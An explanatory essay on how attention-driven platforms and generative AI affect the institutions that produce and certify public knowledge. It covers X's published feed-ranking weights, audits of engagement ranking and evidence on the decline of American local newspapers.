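# How attention-driven media and generative AI affect the institutions that produce, check and spread public knowledge

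## What are epistemic institutions, and how do they turn claims into public knowledge?

An epistemic institution is an organisation or practice whose purpose is to produce, check, preserve or spread knowledge. Examples include newspapers, universities, scientific journals, encyclopedias and peer review, in which a journal asks outside specialists to examine a study before publishing it. Most of what people know about medicine, government or distant countries came to them through these institutions. Online platforms that earn money by capturing attention now compete with them for readers and advertising. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, now answers questions that people used to take to a newspaper or a reference book.

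The work of these institutions divides into four jobs. Production is finding things out, for example by running a trial, interviewing a witness or reading an archive. Certification is vouching for a claim or for a person's competence, for example by publishing a paper or awarding a degree. Distribution gets the claim to people who can use it, and funding pays for the other three jobs. A newspaper does all four, but they can also be split among different organizations.

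New technology can change how claims are distributed without changing how they are certified. The printing press made distribution far cheaper but did nothing to certify what was printed. The American journalist Jonathan Rauch, in *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2018), traces modern habits of organised checking to the reaction against the chaos and religious wars that followed the arrival of printing.

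### One claim, from study to reader

Suppose a hospital research team finds that a common sleeping pill makes people over seventy more likely to fall. The team checks the finding first, with a statistician rerunning the analysis and the co-authors reading the draft. The constitutional scholar Vicki Jackson, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that large teams create more chances for review but can also lead each contributor to look only at their own part. A serious error can lead to a retraction, lost grants and a damaged reputation. Other researchers could repeat the study, but Jackson points out that in some fields grants go more readily to novel findings, so funding already affects how much checking happens.

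The team then submits the paper to a journal, whose editor sends it to two or three specialists. They look for weak methods and unsupported conclusions, but they seldom see the patient records and almost never repeat the work. Most are unpaid and anonymous, so a reviewer who misses an error loses very little, while the journal and the authors are embarrassed.

A health reporter writes about the published paper. Her editor may help choose the story, then asks whether the facts support it and edits the final text. According to Jackson, an editor is involved for longer than a peer reviewer and is also the writer's ally, while a reviewer keeps a distance from the author. Journalists can lose their jobs over mistakes. CNN fired three senior journalists in 2017 for getting a story wrong, which Rauch takes as a sign that the network's standards worked. But the reporter and her editor mostly check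 that the article matches the paper, and rely on the journal to make sure the paper is sound.

The last person in the chain is a 75-year-old woman who takes the pill. She has the most to lose but can check almost nothing. She may break a hip if the finding is true and she never hears of it, or give up a drug she needs if it is false and she believes it.

### Why readers rely on signals

This reader depends on what philosophers call testimony, which means she believes something because someone else says so. To check the claim herself, she would need the patient records, training in statistics and several free months. Her doctor is hardly better placed, and neither are researchers outside their own speciality. Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, uses the term "knowledge intermediaries" for the agents who pass information from its producers to citizens, and treats trust in them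 as a separate problem from trust in the science. In practice the reader asks whether the source is worth believing, because she has some hope of answering that question.

She answers it with signals. A costly signal is evidence of quality that is informative because it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality. Economists put the condition simply. Let *B* be the benefit of being believed. A signal separates good sources from bad ones when

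cost to a competent source < *B* < cost to an incompetent source,

since only competent sources then find it worth sending. A medical degree fits the condition, because the years of examinations are much harder on someone who cannot learn the material. Polished prose used to fit it loosely: writing clearly about pharmacology took some knowledge of pharmacology. A known masthead works by a different route. Its owners spent decades building a reputation that one scandal could wreck, so they have a reason to check before they print.

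Relying on signals saves a lot of effort, but it can fail in two ways. A genuine signal can accompany a bad claim. And if a new tool lets incompetent sources produce a signal for less than *B*, everyone sends it and it no longer distinguishes them from competent ones, as has begun to happen with good prose.

### What makes such an institution good

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed judging social practices by their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, his 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World* took two values from the traditional theory of knowledge, possessing truth and avoiding error, and applied them to social life. By this standard, a journal, a court procedure or a search engine is good to the extent that it leads people to true beliefs on questions they care about. The two values can conflict, since a journal that accepts more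 submissions will publish more truths but also more errors. Goldman also insists that only true beliefs can be knowledge, so a belief does not become knowledge just because a whole community shares it.

Rauch starts with the procedure for testing claims, which he describes as the work of a decentralised community of "critical testers who hunt for each other's errors", including scholars, journalists, courts and intelligence analysts. He compares the process to a funnel. Anyone may propose any hypothesis at the wide end without being punished, but only the few claims that survive criticism reach textbooks and front pages at the narrow end, and their authors receive the professorships and prizes. The Washington Examiner's *How to seek truth* reports two rules for this process from Rauch's later book: no one gets the final say, and no one has personal authority. Linus Pauling's Nobel Prize in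 chemistry, for example, did not exempt his claims about vitamin C from scrutiny.

Rauch defines objective reality as the set of propositions that have so far withstood testing, whereas for Goldman a proposition could withstand every test and still be false. Goldman's standard is more demanding, and it is hard to apply because nobody has an independent list of truths to check the institutions against. Researchers who test what people know about politics or health, for example, normally mark the answers against facts that journalists, scientists or statistical offices have already certified.

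Jackson defines "knowledge institutions" as public and private bodies whose central purpose is to create, disseminate and preserve knowledge. She includes libraries, museums and government statistical offices alongside universities and the press. She argues that these institutions do things no individual can. They pass methods of verification from one generation to the next, and they have lawyers and money to protect the people who do the work. She therefore pays close attention to independence and to arrangements that keep the people who handle funding from steering the production of knowledge, such as academic tenure and the *New York Times* rules that limit contact between the newsroom and the business side.

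One objection to all three accounts is that these institutions make serious mistakes and shut people out. Rauch mentions the replication crisis in science (many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work) and worries about liberal bias in the press. A reviewer of his book in Critical Inquiry objects that power regulates who gets to take part. According to the reviewer, Rauch answers that silenced groups should continue the long struggle to be heard, but the reviewer finds it unacceptable that anyone should have to fight for two hundred years. Shutting people out also means losing knowledge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* describes standpoint epistemology, the view that marginalised people who engage in political activism are especially likely to understand the conditions of their own marginalisation. Similarly, if trials of the sleeping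 pill enrol few people over seventy, researchers won't notice the falls until someone listens to elderly patients.

Rauch's reply is to repair the defects and keep the institutions. Jackson likewise expects human institutions to fail at times and asks that they correct themselves. Self-correction is a reasonable standard, partly because researchers can measure how long an error stands and whether the correction reaches the people who believed the original. It works less well for exclusion, because when the people who would have asked a question are absent, there is no record of the omission comparable to a retraction.

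### When information is cheap

Rauch's funnel depends on the power to ignore claims. Editors, reviewers and teachers decline to pass on claims that fail the tests, but nobody is jailed for making them. For much of the twentieth century, the cost of distribution also helped limit the spread of such claims. Rauch's example is the *Weekly World News*, an American tabloid that made up its stories. It had to pay writers and printers, and pay supermarkets for rack space, while the Associated Press could sell one real report to newspapers everywhere. Distributing a story online costs almost nothing.

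The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce. Whoever allocates that attention gains power over what the public knows. In an attention economy, firms make money by capturing attention and selling it to advertisers, and they can do so without checking whether a claim has passed any test.

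### Two expectations about AI

Generative AI makes claims easier to write as well as to distribute. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By "institution" they mean the shared norms of a field such as journalism or higher education, not the organisations that put those norms into practice. They argue that AI erodes these norms even when everyone uses it as intended. In their account, staff who hand tasks to AI lose their skills, and juniors no longer learn from seniors. Automated decisions remove chances to ask for a reason or object, and people who deal mostly with agreeable AI systems lose practice at arguing with colleagues who disagree.

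Part of this argument would hold however much AI improved. Hartzog and Silbey say that someone must find and fix AI's errors, and that even when AI is right, the people it replaces become less skilled and less valued. A journal that uses AI to screen its statistics might catch more errors this year, but after ten years it might have trained fewer people who can catch them without AI. The article's evidence is weaker than its language suggests. It relies on theory, selected cases and some early studies. In one study, 50% of workers who received shoddy AI-generated material from colleagues came to see those colleagues as less capable, and 42% came to see them as less trustworthy. Those figures measure opinions of co-workers and do not show that an institution is failing.

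Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to function. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, says his abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the realistic alternative to flawed AI advice is no advice. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both articles for the legal journal Jotwell, finds this objection somewhat beside the point, since Hartzog and Silbey care more about the social processes inside institutions than about their output. But he thinks it exposes a gap in their argument. Trust in institutions was falling, and commitment to their rules was weakening, well before chatbots arrived, so AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun.

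The rival hope is that AI makes checking and access cheap. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) gives rough cost estimates. Deciding whether a social media post needs a correction, and drafting one, might cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Flagging misleading rhetoric in everything one person reads would cost more. An hour's reading is about 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per call, that comes to three million tokens, which would cost between a dollar and hundreds of dollars at the prices of the time. Forethought expects the harder obstacles to be social: whether people adopt such tools, and whether they trust the good versions and distrust the misleading ones.

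The essayist Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that language models move it back. He calls language models a "technocratising force" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

These expectations conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different jobs. The hope is mostly about how knowledge is distributed and certified over the next few years. Hartzog and Silbey worry about the people who produce and certify knowledge, and what happens once they are gone. A chatbot could give a reader better answers about her sleeping pill while the newspaper that used to employ a health reporter closes.

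### Reading the evidence

Two kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A trend records what happened over time, such as newspapers closing while social media grew. It shows the size of a change but cannot by itself identify the cause, since much else changed in the same years. In a randomized experiment, researchers use chance to decide who gets the treatment, such as a month without a social media app. Chance makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference beyond what luck would produce comes from the treatment. The UK government's AI Security Institute used both approaches in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* It found that about one in eight voters turned to chatbots for information around the 2024 general election, but the researchers needed a separate experiment to learn how this affects voters' knowledge. Most experiments last weeks and change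 things for a few thousand people while the rest of society carries on as before, so they cannot show what happens when a whole country's news business changes.

Researchers often report the result in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically fall from the average. On a current-affairs quiz with an average score of 50 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is two points. If the scores follow a bell curve, this small effect moves a person from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations is ten points and moves the same person to about the 69th percentile.

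The margin of error matters as much as the estimate. With 100 people in each of two groups, it is roughly 0.28 standard deviations either way, so researchers could easily miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations and report finding none. With 10,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.03, and a finding of "no effect" rules out all but very small effects.

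## How does a social media feed decide what people see?

Social media platforms use recommender systems, software that chooses and orders what each user sees from a pool of items far too large to view in full. The simplest option is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Engagement-based ranking instead orders posts by how likely the user is to click, watch, reply or share. Outsiders know more about the ranking on X (called Twitter until July 2023) than on other platforms because X has published much of its code.

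### How a post reaches the screen

X builds a new feed each time a user opens the app, starting with a pool of candidate posts. According to X, some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from a search of the whole platform. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of the code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts per request, of which the user sees 35.

Next, a model estimates how this particular user would react to each candidate. It makes about sixty predictions per post, including the chance of a like, a reply, a share or a complaint, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking. The system then combines the predictions into one number:

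score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is the weight that the company has given to that action.

Finally, the system filters and reorders the posts. Filters that run before scoring remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. Safety checks run after scoring, so X selects 50 posts to make sure 35 are left. X also multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. An author's first post keeps its full score. The score of a post that follows *k* others by the same author is multiplied by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, which is 0.625 for the second post and about 0.44 for the third.

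### Why the weights matter

Suppose a feed could show either of two posts about the sleeping-pill study first. Post A is a health reporter's summary. Post B accuses doctors of hiding the danger, and people tend to argue with it. The model predicts that a certain user has a 0.08 chance of liking Post A, a 0.005 chance of replying to it and a 0.01 chance of sharing it. For Post B, the chances are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02.

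If every action has a weight of 1, A leads:

- A: 0.08 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.095
- B: 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08

If a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a share 5, B leads by a wide margin:

- A: 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.18
- B: 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.43

The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. With the weights on likes and shares held at 1, B overtakes A once the weight on replies exceeds 1.6, which is well below 10.

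A company cannot determine from user data whether a reply should count for more than 1.6 likes. It can run tests to find the weights that keep people on the app longest, but then it has already chosen time on the app as its goal. Choosing the weights is therefore an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on the front page. Unlike a newspaper editor, who reads the story first, the company sets its weights once for millions of posts that nobody there has read. The formula also has no term for whether the accusation in post B is true.

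### What platforms have disclosed

Several large platforms rank content by predicted engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples: YouTube's 2016 paper on its recommendations, and a 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

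In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking weights under the name "meaningful social interactions". *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions from strangers, small pages and groups of people who were not friends.

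Twitter published part of its code on 31 March 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that key parameters and the trained models were missing, but Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the ranking formula in an explanatory file. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply counted 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted 75 times as much. Allen thought the emphasis on replies was very similar to that in Facebook's formula.

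By those figures, a reply was worth 54 likes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consulted the file three years later and reported a figure of up to 27 in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). A revision probably explains the difference. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed soon after the release that Twitter had already updated the file once, and that platforms change their weights often.

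In January 2026 X released the code of a new ranking system. According to PPC Land, X had replaced its hand-written ranking features with a model based on Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes predictions from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. Researchers complained that the release did little to explain how X worked (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). On 13 August X went much further and published the weights it was using. TechCrunch reported that the published code had grown 10 to 15 times larger (cited in Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026), on the Russian security site SecurityLab, lists the main weights.

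| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. Some readers divided 234, the size of the weight for a report, by 0.5, the weight for a like, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct them.

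With X's weights, and counting a share as a repost, sleeping-pill post A scores 0.075 and post B scores 0.185. If the model also predicts a 1 in 2,000 chance that this user will report B, B's score drops by 0.117 to 0.068, and A moves ahead. A user who never reports anything would still see B first.

These weights may already be out of date. In October 2026 Musk announced two more changes, which *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

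### How feeds feed themselves

The model learns to predict from how people responded to earlier feeds, so its past choices affect its later ones. A post that it ranks low gets few views and few likes, and the next round of training treats the missing likes as evidence of low interest. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, measured an amplification of about −88% for tweets that had received no likes. They counted the likes weeks after publication, so the figure reflects both Twitter hiding tweets that people were unlikely to like and tweets going without likes because Twitter had hidden them. To offset this slightly, X can now lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed, where it may attract some reactions.

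Ranking also influences what people post. If angry posts spread further, some authors will write more of them, much as newsrooms test headlines and use the ones that get more clicks. Those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Users also tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so someone who switches to a chronological feed after several years of ranked ones will see posts from accounts that the ranking helped to choose.

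Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of these loops. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, developed a theory of how popularity-based ranking and user behaviour affect each other, with consequences for engagement, misinformation and polarization. D'Ignazi and colleagues, a team that includes Germano and Gómez, built a version that they could test on people. Readers see a ranked list of *N* news articles about one event. The chance that a reader clicks on the article at rank *r* is proportional to

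*β*^(*N* − *r*) × *C*

Here *β* measures how much more attention each higher place attracts, and *C* is how often people with the reader's politics choose articles with that political leaning. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + *η*. In the lists shown to other political groups, the model multiplies these gains by 1 − *λ*. When *λ* is 0, everyone sees the same list, and when *λ* is 1, the left, the centre and the right each see a list based only on their own group's clicks.

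The team first studied the behaviour of 432 Americans and estimated *β* at about 1.09, which makes the top article in a list of ten roughly twice as likely to attract a click as the bottom one. Readers with strong views liked or shared about half the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for moderates and people in the centre. Any weight a feed puts on likes and shares therefore gives strongly partisan readers extra influence over what everyone in their group sees next.

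In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists of articles that changed with each reader's clicks. Some lists were the same for everyone and ignored likes and shares (*λ* = 0, *η* = 0). Others were fully personalized and rewarded likes and shares very heavily (*λ* = 1, *η* = 100). On the personalized lists, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on the most extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

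This is good evidence that the loop can operate, but weaker evidence about how strong it is on a real platform. D'Ignazi and colleagues made every participant click on exactly one article and ran only three lists for each combination of topic and setting. They also changed personalization and the reward together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In their simulations, personalization had the larger effect.

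### An audit of Twitter's ranking

To learn what a real ranking system adds, researchers have to compare its output with what the same user would otherwise have seen. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's apparent emotions and their own, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

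Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and among political tweets the gap was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

Milli and colleagues found that readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness, and that anger rose most. They had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a company would want its users to come back.

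The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets on one occasion, so it cannot show whether the ill feeling lasted. Experiments that changed people's feeds for weeks or months provide evidence on that question. The audit may also understate the ranking's long-term effect on what people see, because authors and follow lists had already adapted to the ranking, which influenced the chronological feed too.

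### Do people get what they choose?

Platforms can defend ranking on two grounds, and the first is volume. Someone who follows 500 accounts that each post four times a day receives 2,000 posts a day, which would take nearly three hours to read at five seconds each. A chronological feed favors frequent posters, since an account that posts forty times a day gets ten times the space of one that posts four times. So some selection is necessary, but this argument supports ranking in general, not any particular set of weights.

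The second defence is that people choose what they click, so a feed that predicts their clicks gives them what they want. Some evidence supports this. Twitter's internal tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many critics had blamed its recommendations.

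Milli and colleagues tested this defence by asking people directly. Across all tweets, participants preferred the ranked feed to the chronological one by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. By people's own account, then, the defence holds weakly for tweets in general and fails for political ones. Some of the gap between survey answers and clicks may arise because people give respectable answers in surveys and reveal their real tastes when they click. But people also click on things they regret and don't want more of, and a system trained on clicks cannot distinguish the two cases.

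Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap by a different method. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. For posts that X's ranking favoured, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.15). It was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

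Epstein and colleagues also found that people's likes and reposts fitted their values. Replies fitted much less well, and among Democrats they went slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to posts to argue with them. The researchers suggest that giving replies heavy weight leads the system to show people more of what they object to. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual actions covers only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If they are right, the feed depends on the platform's choices as well as the user's, because a user's likes and replies can point in different directions and the company's weights determine which of them the feed follows.

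Platforms can also rank posts in other ways. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and one gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

However, giving people the tweets they say they want can mean showing them fewer from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly for this reason. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers then used hostility to break ties, putting the calmer of two equally wanted tweets first. This greatly reduced hostile content without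 filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side.

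## What did the market for attention do to news organisations?

For most of the twentieth century, American newspapers sold news, sport, comics and television listings together for a small price. They also sold advertising. Shops bought display advertisements, the large ones printed beside the articles, and people with a car to sell or a flat to let paid by the line for classified advertisements. Classifieds brought in about $19.6 billion in 2000, roughly two-fifths of the industry's advertising income, according to the Newspaper Association of America. The combined income from readers and advertisers paid for reporting that few readers would have bought on its own.

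### How the bundle worked

Suppose a town paper takes in $4 million a year from classifieds, $4 million from display advertising and $2 million from readers. Printing, delivery and sales cost $6 million and the newsroom costs $2.5 million, which leaves a profit of $1.5 million. One reporter, who costs $80,000, covers the town council. If 1,000 people follow her articles and would each pay $10 a year for them, her work would bring in $10,000, which is $70,000 less than she costs. The owner can still afford her, and covering the town thoroughly helps the paper attract the wide readership that advertisers pay to reach.

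People who never read a reporter's articles also benefit from her work, because officials tend to be more careful with public money when they expect a reporter in the room. The newspaper has no way to charge these non-readers for that benefit.

Without the classifieds, income drops to $6 million against costs of $8.5 million. The $2.5 million shortfall is as large as the entire newsroom budget. The presses and delivery vans cost nearly as much to run for a thinner paper, so the owner looks for savings in staff.

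### What Craigslist did

Craigslist, a website that lets people post most classified ads for free, began in San Francisco in 1995 and spread to other American cities. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) used differences in when it reached US counties between 1995 and 2009 to isolate how losing classified ads affected newspapers.

Comparing cities that had Craigslist with cities that didn't could mislead, since the site didn't choose its cities at random. So the economists also compared newspapers that had relied heavily on classifieds with newspapers that had relied on them less:

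effect = (change at classified-dependent papers after Craigslist arrived) − (change at other papers after Craigslist arrived)

Faster home internet, for example, should have hurt both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any effect that was equal in both. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without Craigslist.

The papers that depended on classified ads lost significantly more newsroom and management staff. Editors who covered politics were especially likely to leave, and the papers then published less political news. Readership also fell, most of all among people with a strong interest in politics. This is the best evidence that the advertising market affected what newspapers reported, because it covers each step from lost income to lost coverage.

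Losing classified ads also hurt newspapers' other sources of income. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, an earlier analysis of Craigslist's arrival, found that newspapers with more classified income to lose raised their subscription prices, lost circulation and had to charge less for display ads. Craigslist also saved people who placed classified ads an estimated $5 billion between 2000 and 2007.

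Craigslist drew classified ads away from newspapers because it was cheaper, not because it ranked posts by engagement or tried to hold anyone's attention. Much of the early damage to newspapers therefore had little to do with social media feeds. The competition for attention did more harm to display advertising. Instead of paying for a whole town to see its ad, a mattress shop could use Google to reach people who had just searched for a mattress, or Facebook to select people by age, location and interests.

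### When every article has its own number

A print editor knew how many copies the paper sold but had only surveys and letters to suggest which articles people read. Web analytics gave each article its own audience figure, often within minutes. An editor could now see, for example, that 1,000 people had opened a council report and 40,000 had opened a celebrity story. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, the council report earns $5 and the celebrity story earns $200.

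Editors could also test headlines on readers. Upworthy, an American site that became famous for viral headlines in the early 2010s, wrote several headlines for a story, showed them to visitors at random and kept the one that attracted the most clicks. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these experiments. The data cover about 105,000 versions of stories, which readers saw more than 370 million times and clicked on about 5.7 million times.

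For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms, while positive words lowered it. Readers clicked about 1.5% of the time, so one more negative word would add roughly 350 clicks to the 15,400 that a headline would otherwise get from a million views. Sad words raised the click-through rate, fearful words lowered it, and angry words had no clear effect. Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found that anger was prominent in Twitter's ranked feed.

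The design is strong because the story stayed the same and readers were randomly assigned different headlines. But Upworthy had an unusual audience, and its writers used slightly more positive words than negative ones. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, another analysis of headline experiments, reviews older findings that people generally prefer positive language when they write, while bad events have more influence on attention and memory.

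Social media sharing adds to the incentive to publish negative news. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* examined 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites and found that social media users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative ones. Both this study and the Upworthy analysis measured the reward for negative news but did not observe editors at work. Editors at a news organisation with a secure income can ignore a small reward more easily than editors at one that has just lost its classified advertising.

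### Depending on Facebook

In the early 2010s Facebook became one of the largest sources of visitors to news sites. This referral traffic (visits through links on other platforms) cost publishers nothing, and many of them hired staff to write headlines and make videos for Facebook's feed. Facebook had promised them nothing in return and could change how it ranked posts at any time. Publishers would learn of a change from their own traffic figures.

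In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", which reduced the space for publishers' posts. Slate, an online magazine, reported that its monthly visits from Facebook fell by 87%, from 28 million in January 2017 to under 4 million in May 2018. Part of that fall came before the announcement, so the change cannot account for all of it.

In August 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying publishers under a new law. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. That figure doesn't measure lost income, and some readers will have gone to the outlets' own sites. Small local outlets had the most trouble replacing Facebook, because many had no other cheap way to reach people who didn't already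 visit their sites.

Under the old bundle, newspapers also depended on advertisers who didn't care about journalism. But a town paper had hundreds of advertisers, and no single one could halve its audience overnight.

### American local news in 2026

The Medill School of Journalism at Northwestern University has counted local news outlets across the United States for several years. In its October 2026 report, it found 238 news deserts, meaning counties with no locally based source of news. That is 26 more than a year earlier, the largest one-year rise in at least five years according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026).

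Nearly three newspapers closed each week between July 2025 and August 2026. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) counted 170 closures in that period and about 5,400 remaining newspapers, 40% fewer than two decades ago. Poynter (2025) reported 136 closures in the previous year, or about 2.6 a week. The newer count covers slightly more than a year, so comparing the totals overstates the increase.

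Another 1,500 or so counties have only one source left. 47 million Americans now have little or no access to local news, according to 久遠 (2026), *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* ("US news deserts rise by 26 counties in a year to 238, with 170 newspapers closed or merged"). The previous year's estimate, in the Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), was 50 million. One likely reason the number fell while news deserts spread is that Medill included commercial television stations for the first time in 2026, so some counties were recorded as having another source even though they had no additional reporters.

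Newspaper jobs have fallen faster than the number of newspapers. Newspaper employment fell 75%, from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,500 in 2024, according to federal data in the Courier-Herald. ReportEarth's *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* gives a preliminary figure of 78,800 for December 2025, down 8% from 85,700 a year earlier. These totals include printers, drivers and advertising staff, so they overstate the number of journalists. *Research on Local News*, by Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for support for local journalism, finds 67% fewer reporters for every $100 million that local governments spend. It also counts at least 1,000 "ghost newspapers", which have lost at least half their staff but still publish, so their counties are not listed as news deserts.

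Newspapers lost readers online as well as in print. Traffic to their websites fell by 50% in four years, according to the 2026 report. AI answers may explain some of the recent loss, but not the whole decline.

The ten largest owners of local TV newsrooms control 75% of them, while the ten largest newspaper owners control less than a quarter of papers, according to the Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026). In Indianapolis, a local company that already owned one station took over a second in March 2026, and most of the second station's 60 or so staff immediately lost their jobs. The news director of a Fox station there argues that shared ownership lets his newsroom cover more than any rival can. But viewers tell Tracey Compton, the city's public editor, who represents the audience to news organisations, that the news is repetitive from night to morning.

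### Where people now get news, and how far they trust it

The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. It found that, for the first time, social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news worldwide, ahead of both television and news organisations' own sites and apps. The shift has occurred in all age groups but has gone furthest among the young. Among people aged 18 to 24, 56% have never regularly read a newspaper.

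Trust in news fell to 37%, the lowest level since measurement began in 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. It dropped in 29 of the 48 markets surveyed, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, says people still largely trust the news providers they know best.

The platforms may not be responsible for the distrust, since people who already distrust newspapers may be quicker to leave them for YouTube. Someone who sees headlines from many unfamiliar outlets in a feed may also rate "the news" as less trustworthy without trusting their own newspaper any less. And lower trust is an improvement when the outlet is unreliable.

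### What happens when a paper closes

Closures in 2026 left five counties along a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional daily, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work there, told the Local News Initiative that nobody regularly gets to the outlying counties.

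American local governments appear to pay more to borrow after a local newspaper closes. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Gao, Lee and Murphy compared governments' borrowing costs before and after a closure, using similar places without a closure as a benchmark. Costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. On a $20 million bond, an increase of 0.1 points costs taxpayers $20,000 a year. The researchers argue that officials manage money less carefully without newspaper scrutiny, so investors demand higher interest to cover the risk.

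Split-ticket voting, in which a person supports different parties for different offices, also fell by 1.9% in places that lost a newspaper, according to *Newspaper closures polarize voting behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018). A voter who knows only the party of a candidate for the state legislature will probably vote by party.

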